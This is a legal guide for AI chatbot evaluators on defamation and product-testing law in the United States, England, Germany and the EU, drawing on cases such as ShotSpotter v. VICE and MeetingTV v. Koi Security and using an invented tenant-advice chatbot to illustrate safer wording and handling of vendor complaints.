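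The fair report privilege protects accurate accounts of official proceedings, even if the allegations they report turn out to be false. California's version covers court cases, legislative hearings and other public proceedings. An evaluator can write that a state attorney general has accused a vendor of misleading parents if the complaint contains that accusation. The privilege doesn't cover the evaluator's own test results.

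Readers must also be able to tell that the publisher is reporting on a proceeding. Fox News relied on the fair report privilege when the voting-machine company Dominion sued it over claims of election fraud. In December 2021 a Delaware judge let the case continue, partly because viewers might not have known whether Fox was describing legal proceedings and partly because some of its statements went well beyond them. Omitting "the complaint alleges" can expose the publisher to liability, even though repeating it in every sentence looks clumsy.

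### ShotSpotter v. VICE Media

The closest case to a report naming an AI product concerns ShotSpotter, which sells police departments a network of microphones for detecting gunshots. Its software filters out noises that are probably fireworks or helicopters, staff listen to the rest, and the company sends police the location of suspected gunfire, usually within a minute.

On 26 July 2021 VICE published an article headlined "Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence from Gunshot-Detecting AI." It relied mainly on records from three criminal cases. ShotSpotter (2021) says it asked for a retraction and VICE refused. The company then sued in Delaware over 15 statements: 11 in the article, three in tweets by the editor Jason Koebler, and one in a podcast.

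ShotSpotter sued for defamation "per se," the kind in which a court can presume harm. It sought $300.1 million: $50 million in general damages, $50 million for future profits, $100 million for the company's lost value, $100 million in punitive damages and $100,000 for the cost of fighting what it called a disinformation campaign.

A Delaware Superior Court judge dismissed *ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC* on 30 June 2022, before either side had to hand over internal documents. The court's opinion explains the decision statement by statement.

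ShotSpotter objected most to the word "alter," which it took as an accusation of tampering with evidence. But its own forensic engineer, Paul Greene, had testified about changes made at customers' request. In one case, the system had detected two shots. About an hour later, Chicago police asked the company to search for more, and it found five. Greene said such requests happened "on a semiregular basis with all of our customers." In another case, he testified that staff changed a sound's classification on a customer's instructions, which he said "happens all the time."

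The judge looked up "alter" in a dictionary and found that it could simply mean making something different. On that reading, the headline captured the substance of Greene's testimony. The article also said it drew on court documents, so the fair report privilege protected the statements about altering alerts.

This reading favored VICE. A police force that asks for a second look at a recording may be trying to find the truth, but many readers would have understood "alter evidence" as something worse. "Police ask ShotSpotter to change its findings" would have conveyed much the same thing and been harder to dispute.

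Koebler's tweets made stronger claims than the article. One said police were asking the company to "fabricate gunshots from thin air." Another said police wanted it to invent shots, and a third ended with "Blatant corruption." Greene had described searching for extra shots and reclassifying sounds, but he hadn't said that anyone invented shots.

The tweets were still protected as opinion. The first linked to the full article, and the other two linked to images of the relevant testimony or passage, so readers could check the facts and reject Koebler's interpretation. In an earlier California case, a hyperlink didn't protect its author because readers could have thought it supported only one of two accusations, whereas Koebler had attached each source directly to the claim it supported.

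An evaluator should link to the evidence, as Koebler did, but avoid his wording. Another judge could decide that "fabricate" states a fact, and that linking to evidence of something milder doesn't make it an opinion. VICE told the court that the tweets had since been deleted.

### Why ShotSpotter couldn't show actual malice

ShotSpotter hadn't disputed that it was a public figure, and the judge pointed out that its complaint mentioned news stories praising it as a lifesaver. ShotSpotter therefore had to show that the people responsible for each statement knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it.

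ShotSpotter argued that VICE had ignored contradictory records, left out favorable facts, chosen its story in advance, wanted to make money and refused to retract. The judge thought most news articles would be open to an accusation of malice if such arguments were enough. VICE had no duty to publish flattering facts, and it had included the main point ShotSpotter made before publication, that courts had admitted ShotSpotter evidence in 190 cases.

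The judge wrote, "Sloppy reporting does not establish recklessness," and contrasted VICE with an author who had said on television that a man had been convicted of drunk driving, even though he had read the man's arrest report, which listed different charges. That author had seen hard evidence against his claim, whereas VICE had, at worst, misread complicated records.

This gives the right of reply some legal weight. If a vendor sends logs showing that the evaluator tested the wrong model, and the evaluator publishes without checking them, the vendor can argue that the evaluator knew about the error. In the Dominion case, the judge mentioned that Fox had received contrary evidence from Dominion, election experts and the Justice Department. A bare denial is much weaker evidence, because it gives the publisher nothing to check.

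VICE later corrected the article's account of the murder case against Michael Williams in an editor's note, which is quoted by SoundThinking, the company formerly called ShotSpotter. Citing a motion by Williams' public defender, the article had reported that the first alert placed the sound a mile from where prosecutors said the murder happened. Court documents that VICE received after publication showed that ShotSpotter had identified the same intersection in both its first alert and its later report.

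The note also clarified a claim that an audio recording in another case had "disappeared." ShotSpotter had deleted the original, but the jury heard an edited copy containing the five alleged gunshots.

The mile was one of the most striking details in the article, and it was wrong. VICE had already won in court by the time of the correction, so the correction had little legal effect on VICE, but it mattered a great deal to readers. An evaluator that relies on a defense lawyer's motion should look for the other side's answer before publishing, even if the privilege would protect the evaluator without one.

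### Imprecise wording: Bose v. Consumers Union

ShotSpotter's case depended on public records. Imprecise wording is harder to avoid when the evidence is what a tester saw or heard, as it was for one reviewer of loudspeakers.

Consumers Union reported that single instruments heard through a Bose system sounded enormous and "tended to wander about the room." Bose demanded a retraction, didn't get one, and sued for product disparagement.

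According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc*, the engineer who supervised the test had written "around the room," which editors changed to "about the room." At trial, he testified that he had heard the sound move only sideways, along the wall, and that this was what he had meant. The judge found this "impossible to believe" and concluded that he had published a false statement with actual malice.

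The appeals court disagreed. Goodale writes that it accepted that the wording was imprecise, but said that if such imprecision were enough, actual malice would "require little more than proof of falsity." The Supreme Court upheld that result in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984), and told appeals courts to examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves instead of deferring to the trial judge.

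Chatbot evaluators face the same difficulty when they describe an answer as "evasive," "hostile" or "encouraging." Bose suggests that an honest attempt to describe something awkward is fairly safe, even if the words don't quite fit. But evaluators can address the difficulty more easily than the loudspeaker engineer could, by printing the chatbot's answer beside the adjective.

The edit probably made no difference to the meaning here, but a headline writer who shortens "gave unsafe advice in two tests" to "gives unsafe advice" has changed the finding. Whoever ran the test should read the final version, including the headline.

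### Alleged test rigging: Suzuki v. Consumers Union

In 1988 *Consumer Reports* rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "Not Acceptable." Judge Tashima of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote that the rating reflected the vehicle's tendency to roll over in tests of sudden avoidance maneuvers. Suzuki sued in 1996, after the magazine mentioned the rating again in its 60th anniversary issue.

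Suzuki accused the testers of rigging the test, not just of being mistaken. Its account, published by The Auto Channel (2002), began by charging that Consumers Union officials had unfairly singled out the Samurai. If testers set out to make a product fail and then report the failure as an ordinary result, they know that the report is misleading. Evidence of rigging can therefore also be evidence of actual malice.

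The trial court dismissed the suit in May 2000. Two years later a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit revived it, holding that a reasonable jury could find that Consumers Union "sought to produce a predetermined result," according to RCFP. In May 2003 the full court voted 13 to 11 not to rehear the appeal.

The panel decided only that Suzuki had enough evidence for a jury to consider, not that anyone had rigged the test. Such a ruling is still a serious defeat for a small publisher, which may not be able to afford a trial. Judge Warren Ferguson warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning would let companies sue over any flaw in a consumer group's test, according to RCFP. Groups supporting Consumers Union told the Supreme Court that "virtually any product evaluation is at risk," as quoted in RCFP's *Supreme Court denies review Suzuki v. Consumers Union*.

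That was probably too gloomy, because the panel relied on evidence that the testers wanted a particular answer, which is different from a flaw in a test. Still, the two can be hard to tell apart from outside, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The parties settled in 2004 without a trial, after Consumers Union had spent about eight years defending its 1988 test of the Samurai. Consumers Union said that it had issued no retraction or correction, had paid Suzuki nothing and stood fully behind the test. Richard Samp, a lawyer for the Washington Legal Foundation, thought Suzuki had settled because the Ninth Circuit's ruling had already restored its reputation, according to RCFP's *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit*.

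AI evaluators can easily create the same suspicion. Red teamers often keep changing a prompt until a chatbot breaks its rules, which is fine if they disclose it. But if they present the 40th prompt as a typical question and leave out the first 39, the test starts to look as if its result was decided in advance. An internal message such as "keep going until this one fails" would then be hard to explain to a jury, though it might be a sensible instruction to a red team. The best answer to this suspicion is a record of every run and the reason for each change.

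The case also shows the danger of repeating an old result, since an evaluator may know more by then than it did when it first published. Before reusing a chatbot's score in an anniversary article or a fundraising email, the evaluator should read any criticism that has arrived since.

### MeetingTV v. Koi Security

A lawsuit filed in 2026 raises the newer question of how careful a researcher has to be with findings that come from AI. The disputed report was about malicious software, not a chatbot's failures, but the question also matters for evaluators because they increasingly use AI in their work.

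On 30 December 2025 the security company Koi Security published a report on a supposed Chinese hacking group that it called DarkSpectre. The report links the group to browser extensions with more than 8.8 million users. Koi Security's *DarkSpectre* lists a domain belonging to MeetingTV, a videoconferencing startup, among the signs of one of the group's campaigns. It also describes Zoomcorder, a MeetingTV recording service, as the operation's "public-facing front," although it calls the service legitimate.

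Security companies use lists like this to decide what to block. According to Techzine's *Koi Security sued over alleged AI-generated report*, MeetingTV's chief executive, Michael Robertson, learned of the report only because other companies had begun blocking the startup's services. He said Koi hadn't contacted him before publication.

Koi removed the domain on 12 February 2026. In its correction, Koi said there was "no evidence" linking the domain to the hackers or their infrastructure, as quoted in Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings*. Robertson said many products kept blocking MeetingTV. By early June some security companies had lowered their warnings from malicious to medium risk, but others had not.

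MeetingTV sued Koi in federal court in California on 18 March and later added Palo Alto Networks, which had bought Koi in April, as a defendant. The complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'The false attributions were the direct product of Koi’s unsupervised reliance'*, blames Koi's "unsupervised reliance" on its AI analysis system, Wings. SC Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations* reports that MeetingTV thinks Koi published the report during the acquisition talks to show off the system.

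There is little evidence that AI caused the error, and human analysts also misidentify domains. MeetingTV says that Twitter X Video Downloader, an extension the report used to connect the campaigns, doesn't exist or doesn't match any of the extensions listed. But Koi's list includes a Firefox extension whose identifier begins "xtwitterdownloader," which could be the same extension. Axios found no direct evidence in MeetingTV's filings that an AI system had produced the mistaken finding.

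Koi and Palo Alto Networks argue that security research is protected speech on a public issue, and that the report never accused MeetingTV itself of being the hackers. Koi adds that other companies may have had their own reasons for blocking MeetingTV, including earlier research by the security firm Proofpoint. That argument could matter a lot if MeetingTV has to prove how much money it lost because of Koi's report.

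The second argument is weaker than it sounds. A company will lose customers if its domain is on a list of malicious infrastructure and its product is presented as the front for a spying operation, even if no one calls the company a hacker. Calling the recording service "legitimate" helps Koi, but a firewall that imports the list will still block the domain.

Much may depend on whether MeetingTV is a public figure. If it is, it will have to show that someone at Koi knew the finding was false or seriously doubted it. Knowing that AI systems sometimes invent things probably isn't the same as doubting this finding. If MeetingTV isn't a public figure, ordinary carelessness could be enough, and publishing an AI system's output without checking it would look careless, as would failing to call the company first.

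Palo Alto Networks asked the court to dismiss the case around the end of June 2026, according to Calcalist's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error*. The request appears to still be pending.

Evaluators who use one model to grade another's answers should take the case seriously even if MeetingTV loses. An AI grader can help sort 10,000 answers, but a person should read every answer the report quotes and check a random sample of the rest.

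### How anti-SLAPP laws differ

Whether an evaluator can use an anti-SLAPP law to end a weak lawsuit early depends partly on where the vendor sues.

California has one of the stronger anti-SLAPP laws. Someone sued over speech on a public issue can ask the court to strike the claim, and the vendor must then show that it will probably win. According to Trellis, the defendant normally has to file the motion within 60 days of receiving the complaint, and the court should hear it within 30 days after that if its schedule allows. A defendant who wins the motion can recover legal fees.

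California's anti-SLAPP law protects speech on a public issue only if the speech contributes to public discussion. The state's Supreme Court has said that judges should look at the particular statement, because almost anything can seem connected to a public issue if a court describes it broadly enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Annual Roundup of California Anti-SLAPP Appellate Decisions* (2020). In a 2019 case it covers, the court held that the law didn't protect confidential reports that a company sold to advertisers, in which it had labeled websites.

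A free public report on how chatbots answer voters should qualify fairly easily, but the same scores might not if they appeared in a private report for one corporate client. This may be why Palo Alto Networks stressed that Koi had published on a public blog "with no paywall" and called the report "safety research, not competitive mudslinging." California's law also excludes some statements that companies make about competitors to sell their own products, which could affect a firm that sells a chatbot and tests rival ones.

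New York also lets some defendants recover their costs, as *Sue First, Lose Later* (Fritz, 2026) describes. More unusually, the state requires anyone suing over public statements on a matter of public interest to prove actual malice, even if they aren't a public figure. An evaluator that made a careless but honest mistake about a tiny vendor would therefore be much safer under New York law than under the law of most other places.

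Colorado's anti-SLAPP law is also meant to end weak claims early while letting stronger ones continue, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The Evolution of Colorado’s Anti-SLAPP Statute* (2026). New Mexico's law is far narrower. It mainly covers speech connected with public hearings, so it would rarely help someone who had tested a chatbot. Some states have no anti-SLAPP law.

A vendor based in a different state from the evaluator can often sue in federal court. In January 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Berk v. Choy* that a Delaware rule for medical malpractice suits didn't apply in federal court because it conflicted with federal procedure. In *Supreme Court Ruling Signals Trouble Ahead for Anti-SLAPP Statutes in Federal Court*, Chance and Cuff (2026) think the same reasoning threatens state anti-SLAPP laws, which often require a plaintiff to show more at the start of a case than federal rules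 do.

In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled that a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion can't appeal immediately, as Cahill's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Anti-SLAPP Denials are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) explains. An evaluator who loses such a motion may have to go through the rest of the case before appealing. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in June 2026, according to Mealey's *U.S. High Court Won’t Review Dismissal Of Appeal In Anti-SLAPP Online Review* (2026).

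On 5 October, the Supreme Court declined to hear *Wealthy, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Spencer Cornelia, et al.* (2026), another case in which it could have clarified how these laws work in federal court. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a federal judge will apply their state's law in full.

Defendants can still ask for an ordinary dismissal, which is how VICE won, but this can be slow and usually doesn't recover their legal fees. Even an early win may not end the case. *Victory! California Appeals Court Refuses to Revive Surveillance Tech CEO’s Meritless Lawsuit* (Noble, 2026) describes a journalist who had to defend a dismissal on appeal.

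### Rewriting four sentences

Suppose an evaluator has tested Quillby, an invented chatbot that advises tenants and costs $20 a month. Its invented vendor, Ostrane, advertises it as "99 percent accurate." The evaluator asked it 200 questions through its website between 5 and 9 October 2026, and Quillby answered 154 correctly. Twenty of the questions were about the deadline for appealing an eviction, and it got nine of those wrong.

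| Risky sentence | Safer sentence | What the change does |
|---|---|---|
| "Quillby gives tenants the wrong eviction deadline." | "Quillby gave the wrong deadline in nine of the 20 answers we collected about appealing an eviction, between 5 and 9 October 2026." | Replaces a claim about every answer, past and present, with one that the saved answers can prove |
| "Ostrane lied about Quillby's accuracy." | "Ostrane advertises Quillby as '99 percent accurate.' It answered 77 percent of our questions correctly. Ostrane did not tell us how it calculated its figure." | Removes a claim about what Ostrane's staff knew and lets readers compare the two numbers |
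| "Quillby is a scam." | "We don't think Quillby is worth $20 a month, because it got 46 of our 200 questions wrong." | Replaces a possible accusation of fraud with an opinion, and gives the facts behind it |
| "Quillby is getting families evicted." | "A tenant who relied on one of these answers could miss the deadline and lose her home. We did not look for tenants who had used Quillby." | Separates a possible harm from one that the evaluator would have to prove had happened |

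The second sentence is the most dangerous of the four. Ostrane may have used easier questions, or counted an answer as correct if any part of it was right. Either could make its advertisement misleading without anyone having lied. If the evaluator obtained an internal email in which someone at Ostrane admitted that the figure was invented, it could make a much stronger claim, but it should quote the email rather than only write "lied."

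A court might protect "scam" as exaggeration, as one did with "blatant corruption." But Koebler used that phrase in an angry tweet, and readers may take such language more literally beside a table of test results. The rewritten sentence is just as useful to someone deciding whether to subscribe.

The safer versions are longer, and an editor will want to shorten them for the headline. "Quillby got nearly half our eviction-deadline questions wrong" is short enough and still true. Social media posts and interviews need the same care, since ShotSpotter sued over three tweets and a podcast as well as the article.

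## Defamation and product-testing law outside the United States

Many countries treat a statement as published wherever someone reads it, so when an evaluator in California publishes a report online, the vendor may be able to sue in London, Munich or Sydney. The vendor might well prefer London to California, because English law makes the publisher prove that a damaging statement is true.

### Where a vendor can sue

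In 2002 the High Court of Australia let the businessman Joseph Gutnick sue the American publisher Dow Jones for defamation in Victoria, over an article that subscribers there had downloaded from servers in New Jersey. AI vendors would find it harder to bring a similar claim, because most companies with ten or more employees can no longer sue for defamation in Australia, though they can still sue over malicious falsehoods about their products.

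England has made it harder for anyone to sue a publisher based outside the UK for defamation. A court can hear the claim only if England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place to bring it, out of all the places where the statement appeared. The vendor of an American chatbot would struggle to show this for a report with 90,000 readers in the United States and 4,000 in England. It would have a much better chance if the chatbot were sold only to English schools.

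In the European Union, a vendor can sue a publisher for its whole loss in the member state where the publisher is based or in the one where the vendor has its main business interests. Since a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the vendor can instead sue for damages in any member state where people can read the report, but only for the loss it suffered there, so a publisher could in theory face a separate suit in every member state.

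If the publisher is outside the EU, each EU country mostly applies its own rules on whether its courts can hear the case. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a man living in Germany sue The New York Times there over an article on its website, because the article had a clear connection with Germany.

A vendor that wins a defamation suit abroad may still not collect any money. Under a 2010 federal law, American courts won't enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does, or the publisher would have lost in the United States too. This helps a nonprofit with all its money in America much more than one with an office and a bank account in London.

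### Serious financial loss in England

The *Defamation Act 2013* sets most of the rules for England and Wales. A company that trades for profit can't win a defamation claim unless the statement has caused it serious financial loss or is likely to. According to the Act's official notes, "likely to cause" covers harm that hasn't yet happened when the claim begins.

The Act sets no minimum financial loss. If Ostrane, the invented vendor of the tenants' chatbot Quillby, lost 30 subscribers who each paid $20 a month, it would lose $7,200 a year. That might be serious for a firm with two employees, but a similar loss would hardly be serious for Google. Either company would also have to connect the loss to the report.

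*Defamation Act 2013* (Wilson, Campbell and colleagues, 2024), a review of the Act's first ten years, notes that courts have given the financial-loss rule relatively little scrutiny. It adds that judges now generally prefer to decide at trial whether harm was serious, though a defendant can ask for an earlier ruling if the vendor has no real prospect of proving serious harm. The rule should defeat many weak claims, but the evaluator may have paid most of its legal bill before the case is decided.

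### Defences for an English publisher

In England, a publisher who relies on truth as a defence to defamation has to show that the statement is substantially true. An evaluator that no longer has its record of the product's answers could easily lose there, though it might still win in the United States, where the vendor usually has to prove the statement false.

The defence of honest opinion has three conditions. The statement must be an opinion, it must indicate its basis, and an honest person could have held it on the facts that existed at the time. The opinion that Quillby isn't worth its price, published with its test score, should meet all three. The defence fails if the evaluator didn't hold the opinion.

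Neither defence helps much if a factual claim turns out to be wrong. The evaluator then needs the public-interest defence, which requires showing that the statement concerned a matter of public interest and that the evaluator reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. The court must consider all the circumstances and make allowance for editorial judgment.

Asking the vendor for comment is often important evidence that the belief was reasonable. In *Serafin v Malkiewicz*, a 2020 case about a Polish-language newspaper in London, the UK Supreme Court said that seeking comment is not a strict requirement, but that not asking could contribute to the defence failing or even be the main reason it fails.

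LexisNexis complained that Stanford researchers never contacted it about their study of legal research tools. In an English court, the researchers could still have used their records to prove what Lexis+ AI had answered. But if they had graded the answers wrongly, they would have needed the public-interest defence and would have had to explain why they hadn't given LexisNexis a chance to point out the mistake. Asking for comment and then ignoring the evidence in the reply would be even harder to explain.

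The Act also creates a privilege, a defence that can apply even if the statement is false, for statements on scientific or academic matters in scientific or academic journals. The editor and at least one independent expert must have reviewed the statement's merit before publication. The defence also covers fair and accurate summaries of the article. It fails if the person who published the statement acted with malice.

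This defence could cover the 2025 journal version of the Stanford study, but not the version the researchers released in May 2024, before peer review. Most chatbot evaluations are never submitted to a journal, and peer review would probably delay the results of an election test until after the election.

### Malicious falsehood

A vendor can also sue for malicious falsehood, England's version of product disparagement. The vendor doesn't have to show that the report harmed its reputation, so the claim suits a report that criticizes the product without suggesting that anyone at the company behaved badly.

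The vendor must prove that the statement was false and that the publisher acted with malice. Malice usually means much the same as actual malice in US law, but it can also mean that the publisher's main motive was to injure the vendor. An honest evaluator that made a careless grading mistake should win, but internal messages about wanting to "bury" a company could help the vendor prove malice.

The vendor normally has to prove financial loss as well. A 1952 law relaxes this rule for statements likely to cause such loss, if they are written or if the loss would come from harm to someone's business. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a claimant who relies on that law but suffered no financial loss can recover only a token sum. A vendor may still think the suit worthwhile if it mainly wants a judge to rule that the report is false.

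### Germany's rule for product tests

German courts have a rule specifically for comparative product tests, which comes from a dispute over ski bindings. BDI reports that a leading German manufacturer sued Stiftung Warentest over a comparison in the November 1969 issue of its magazine, *test*, and that the Federal Court of Justice ruled on 9 December 1975.

The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) restated the rule on comparative product tests in *Voraussetzungen eines zulässigen vergleichenden Warentests* (2023). Such a test is normally lawful if the testers were neutral and competent and tried to be objectively correct. Their method and conclusions must also be defensible, meaning that a reasonable expert could argue for them.

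Testers must try to get the right result, but a test can be lawful even if its result is wrong. They also have considerable freedom to choose the method and products and to decide how to present the findings, but they must treat the products equally and make a comparison that is useful to consumers. The first version of the Stanford study might have had trouble meeting these requirements, because it compared two tools that do different jobs.

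The Munich case concerned a bicycle carrier that fits on a car's tow bar. The carrier flew off in a crash test at 30 kilometers an hour, and *test* rated it "mangelhaft," or deficient. The manufacturer asked the court to ban the report and award damages. It argued that the test was unfair, but didn't deny that the carrier had flown off.

One complaint was that the testers had used a sled without a replica of the back of a car. They had also simulated a crash at 30 kilometers an hour, while the German technical standard for carriers described one at 16. The court replied that the standard sets a minimum and that testers may demand more for safety reasons, since a city crash at 30 is not far-fetched. An AI evaluator could use the same reasoning if a vendor objected that the test was harder than an industry benchmark.

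The manufacturer had also seen the test plan in advance, and its representative had attended the foundation's advisory board meeting. The manufacturer didn't object to the sled then, so the court wouldn't let it object later. This is a good legal reason to show vendors the test plan, though an AI vendor might use the plan to prepare its product for the test.

The closest issue was how the testers had mounted the carrier. The manual required a clamping force of about 461 newtons, but the foundation's spreadsheet listed 434. Nearly two years after publication, two technicians testified that they had tightened the carrier to the required level. One said nobody had recorded the readings at each step. The other said he had a handwritten note with the figure ticked, but he hadn't brought it to court.

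The judges believed them and also noted that the 434 figure came from a different part of the testing. The foundation won in January 2023. Its case would have been easier to prove if the technicians had photographed the gauge before the crash test.

German law also distinguishes the overall rating from the facts behind it. When a manufacturer challenges the whole test, courts usually treat the rating and its reasons as opinion. But if readers would take a particular sentence as a separate, checkable fact, the manufacturer can sue over that sentence as false. Calling a chatbot "deficient" would normally be an opinion, while "it gave the wrong election date in nine of 20 answers" could be a factual claim that has to be true.

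### The smoke-detector ruling

In April 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt held the German product-testing foundation Stiftung Warentest liable in principle for the consequences of a rating it had published in 2020. The foundation had rated a smoke detector made by Pyrexx "poor," then later withdrew the rating because unsuitable test conditions had put the product at a disadvantage. The German newspaper taz reported that the rating had put the manufacturer in financial difficulty.

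Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026), a commentary in a security trade publication, calls the decision a turning point. It changed the law less than that suggests, because German law had required a defensible method since 1975, but its practical effect is large. BDI's older guide for manufacturers could still say that no final judgment had ever ordered the foundation to pay damages.

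The Frankfurt court limited the foundation's liability to its own mistakes, so the foundation doesn't have to pay for errors by an outside laboratory. Many AI evaluators also hire others to run their tests, as Innovating for the Public Good did for its voting study. Under the court's reasoning, such an evaluator might not be liable if the contractor pasted a prompt into the wrong chatbot, but it could still be liable for choosing an unsuitable test or ignoring signs that the results were wrong.

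### When the tester is a competitor

The freedom that German courts give testers doesn't extend to companies that compete with the product's maker. A company that publishes a test to promote its own chatbot must follow Germany's unfair competition law, which allows comparative advertising only if it objectively compares relevant, verifiable features. The company may also have to prove that its damaging claims about a rival are true.

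The same rules can apply when a company uses someone else's test in its advertising, as LexisNexis did with the Stanford figures. In Germany, the researchers could have relied on the rule for independent tests, but LexisNexis would have had to defend the advertisement as a fair comparison between products of the same kind.

An evaluator doesn't become a competitor just because its report helps one vendor sell more than another. In Austria, the Supreme Court held in OGH (1976) that consumer associations informing their members through product tests do not act as competitors, because they don't intend to promote anyone's business. An evaluator that sells its own AI safety tools, or receives money from a vendor it ranks, would find that argument harder to make.

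### The EU's anti-SLAPP directive

The European Union adopted a directive in 2024 to protect people who speak on public matters from abusive lawsuits. Each member state must write its own laws to achieve what the directive requires. The directive covers civil suits but not criminal prosecutions, though several member states still treat defamation as a crime.

It also covers only cases with a cross-border element. Centro Diritti Umani's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* explains that the EU based the law on its power to remove obstacles to judicial cooperation between countries. A suit by a Berlin company against a Berlin charity in a Berlin court would normally fall outside the directive if everything else relevant to the case was also in Germany.

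This limit is less of a problem for AI evaluators than for local journalists. Most of the best-known vendors are American, and many run their European business from Ireland. If one of them sued a German or French charity in the charity's own country, the case would almost always be cross-border.

The directive lets the evaluator ask the court to dismiss a "manifestly unfounded" claim early, and the vendor must then support the claim well enough to show that it isn't. If the suit is abusive, the court can order the vendor to pay the evaluator's full legal costs, unless they are excessive. It can also make the vendor put up money for costs at the start of the case. eucrim's *Anti-SLAPP Directive Published* adds that courts may impose penalties to deter such suits, and that member states must refuse to enforce judgments from outside the EU in manifestly unfounded or abusive suits.

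The directive's "manifestly unfounded" standard is hard to meet. The bicycle-carrier suit failed, but only after the judges had heard two technicians explain how they tightened a clamp. A vendor with a similar complaint about prompts or grading could probably avoid early dismissal too. The directive should help most when a vendor sues over an accurate quotation from its own chatbot.

EU member states had until 7 May 2026 to put the Anti-SLAPP Directive into national law. In *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline*, van Houtert and Pasqua (2026) surveyed the 26 states the directive binds, all but Denmark. Only seven had final laws: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. Finland's parliament had approved a law that was awaiting the president's signature.

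On 15 July the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against 14 states that hadn't reported complete laws implementing the Anti-SLAPP Directive, including Germany, Ireland, Italy and Spain, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026). The other 12 had presumably reported that their laws were complete.

Progress since then has been slow. El Plural's *La Directiva Europea anti-SLAPP que España no ha llegado a transponer* (2026) reported in November that Spain still had no law transposing the anti-SLAPP directive. On 2 December an Austrian parliamentary committee approved an anti-SLAPP bill, according to APA-OTS's *Paket gegen SLAPP-Klagen* (2026), but the full parliament has not yet passed it.

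The national laws also differ in the protection they offer. Austria's bill would cover purely domestic suits, which the directive doesn't require. In *Austria* (Komarova, 2026), media-freedom groups welcome this but ask for tougher penalties and protection in criminal cases. The Dutch government proposed only one change to its code of civil procedure, on security for costs. Italy's government adopted a decree in autumn 2026 that leaves nine in ten cases unprotected, according to OBCT's *SLAPP, il Governo recepisce la direttiva contro le azioni legali temerarie*. This is probably because most such suits are domestic.

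Ireland could matter more than its size suggests because many vendors have offices there. As of May, it had passed rules for dismissing defamation cases early but had not brought them into force. An evaluator sued in Dublin would need to check whether they now apply.

### One report under four sets of rules

The table shows the usual legal position if Ostrane sued over the report that Quillby got 46 of 200 questions wrong. Much would depend on the report's exact wording and on where Ostrane and the evaluator are based.

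| | United States | England and Wales | Germany | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove what? | Ostrane usually has to prove the statement false | The evaluator has to prove it substantially true, except in a malicious falsehood claim | Ostrane usually has to prove a factual claim about the product false; the evaluator may have to prove an accusation against the company | National law decides, but Ostrane must support its claim if the evaluator asks for early dismissal |
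| How much harm? | A financial loss for disparagement; courts sometimes presume harm in defamation | Serious financial loss, actual or likely, for defamation | A false fact must be likely to harm Ostrane's credit or business; damages require a loss | No threshold of its own |
| What protects the test? | Protection for opinion, and the actual malice rule if Ostrane is a public figure | Honest opinion, public interest and the privilege for peer-reviewed work | The rule for neutral, competent tests with a defensible method | Protection for speech on public matters, with no special rule for tests |
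| Can the case end early? | Yes, by ordinary dismissal or under some states' anti-SLAPP laws | Yes, if the claim has no real prospect; a 2023 anti-SLAPP law covers only speech about economic crime | Under ordinary procedure; in July 2026 Germany had not reported a complete law under the directive | Yes, if the claim is manifestly unfounded, the case crosses a border and the country has adopted the rules |

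## After publication: corrections, threats and lawsuits

A vendor that objects to a report naming its product may have found a real mistake, or it may want an accurate report taken down. A lawyer's letter often combines valid corrections with objections to accurate statements. Suppose a lawyer for Ostrane, the invented vendor of the tenants' chatbot Quillby, writes two weeks after publication. The lawyer calls the report "false and defamatory," makes five complaints and demands that the publisher remove it within seven days.

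### The first few days

The evaluator should first make sure nobody deletes any records, even embarrassing ones, including prompts, answers, drafts, grading notes and staff messages. Many messaging apps delete old messages automatically, so someone has to turn that setting off. American courts can penalize a party that loses evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. The evaluator also needs a copy of the report as first published, since any correction will change the public version.

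An evaluator with insurance should send a demand letter to its insurer the day it arrives. Many policies cover only claims reported while the policy is in force, and a demand letter can count as a claim. Insurers also commonly refuse to pay for settlements they didn't approve, so the evaluator shouldn't offer money or admit fault before speaking to its insurer.

Ostrane's seven-day deadline probably has no legal force, but ignoring the letter would be unwise. The evaluator's lawyer can acknowledge it, ask which sentences Ostrane considers false, and request the evidence. If Ostrane also demands in the letter that the evaluator stop using Quillby, the evaluator has to stop testing, because further access could count as unauthorized.

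### Sorting the complaints

The evaluator can then check each complaint against its records. Someone who didn't grade the original answers should do this if possible.

| Ostrane's complaint | What the evaluator finds | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the nine "wrong" eviction deadlines were right | True. One county had changed its rule in September | Correct the count, the total and the headline |
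| The questions were too hard | The report explains how the evaluator chose them | Keep the finding and add the objection |
| The test used an old free version | The records show a current paid account | Keep the finding and send Ostrane the record |
| Quillby has improved since an update on 20 October | The test ran from 5 to 9 October | Keep the score and add a dated note |
| "Not worth $20 a month" is defamatory | It is an opinion, but one of the facts behind it has changed | Keep the opinion and update the number |

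Correcting the two grading mistakes raises the total only from 77 to 78 percent correct. But it leaves Quillby with seven wrong deadlines out of 20, so the headline "Quillby got nearly half our eviction-deadline questions wrong" is false.

A mistake like this may have affected other answers too. If the graders used an outdated list of deadlines, they may also have marked some wrong answers as correct. The evaluator should check every answer graded against that list, for every product in the report, before it publishes new numbers.

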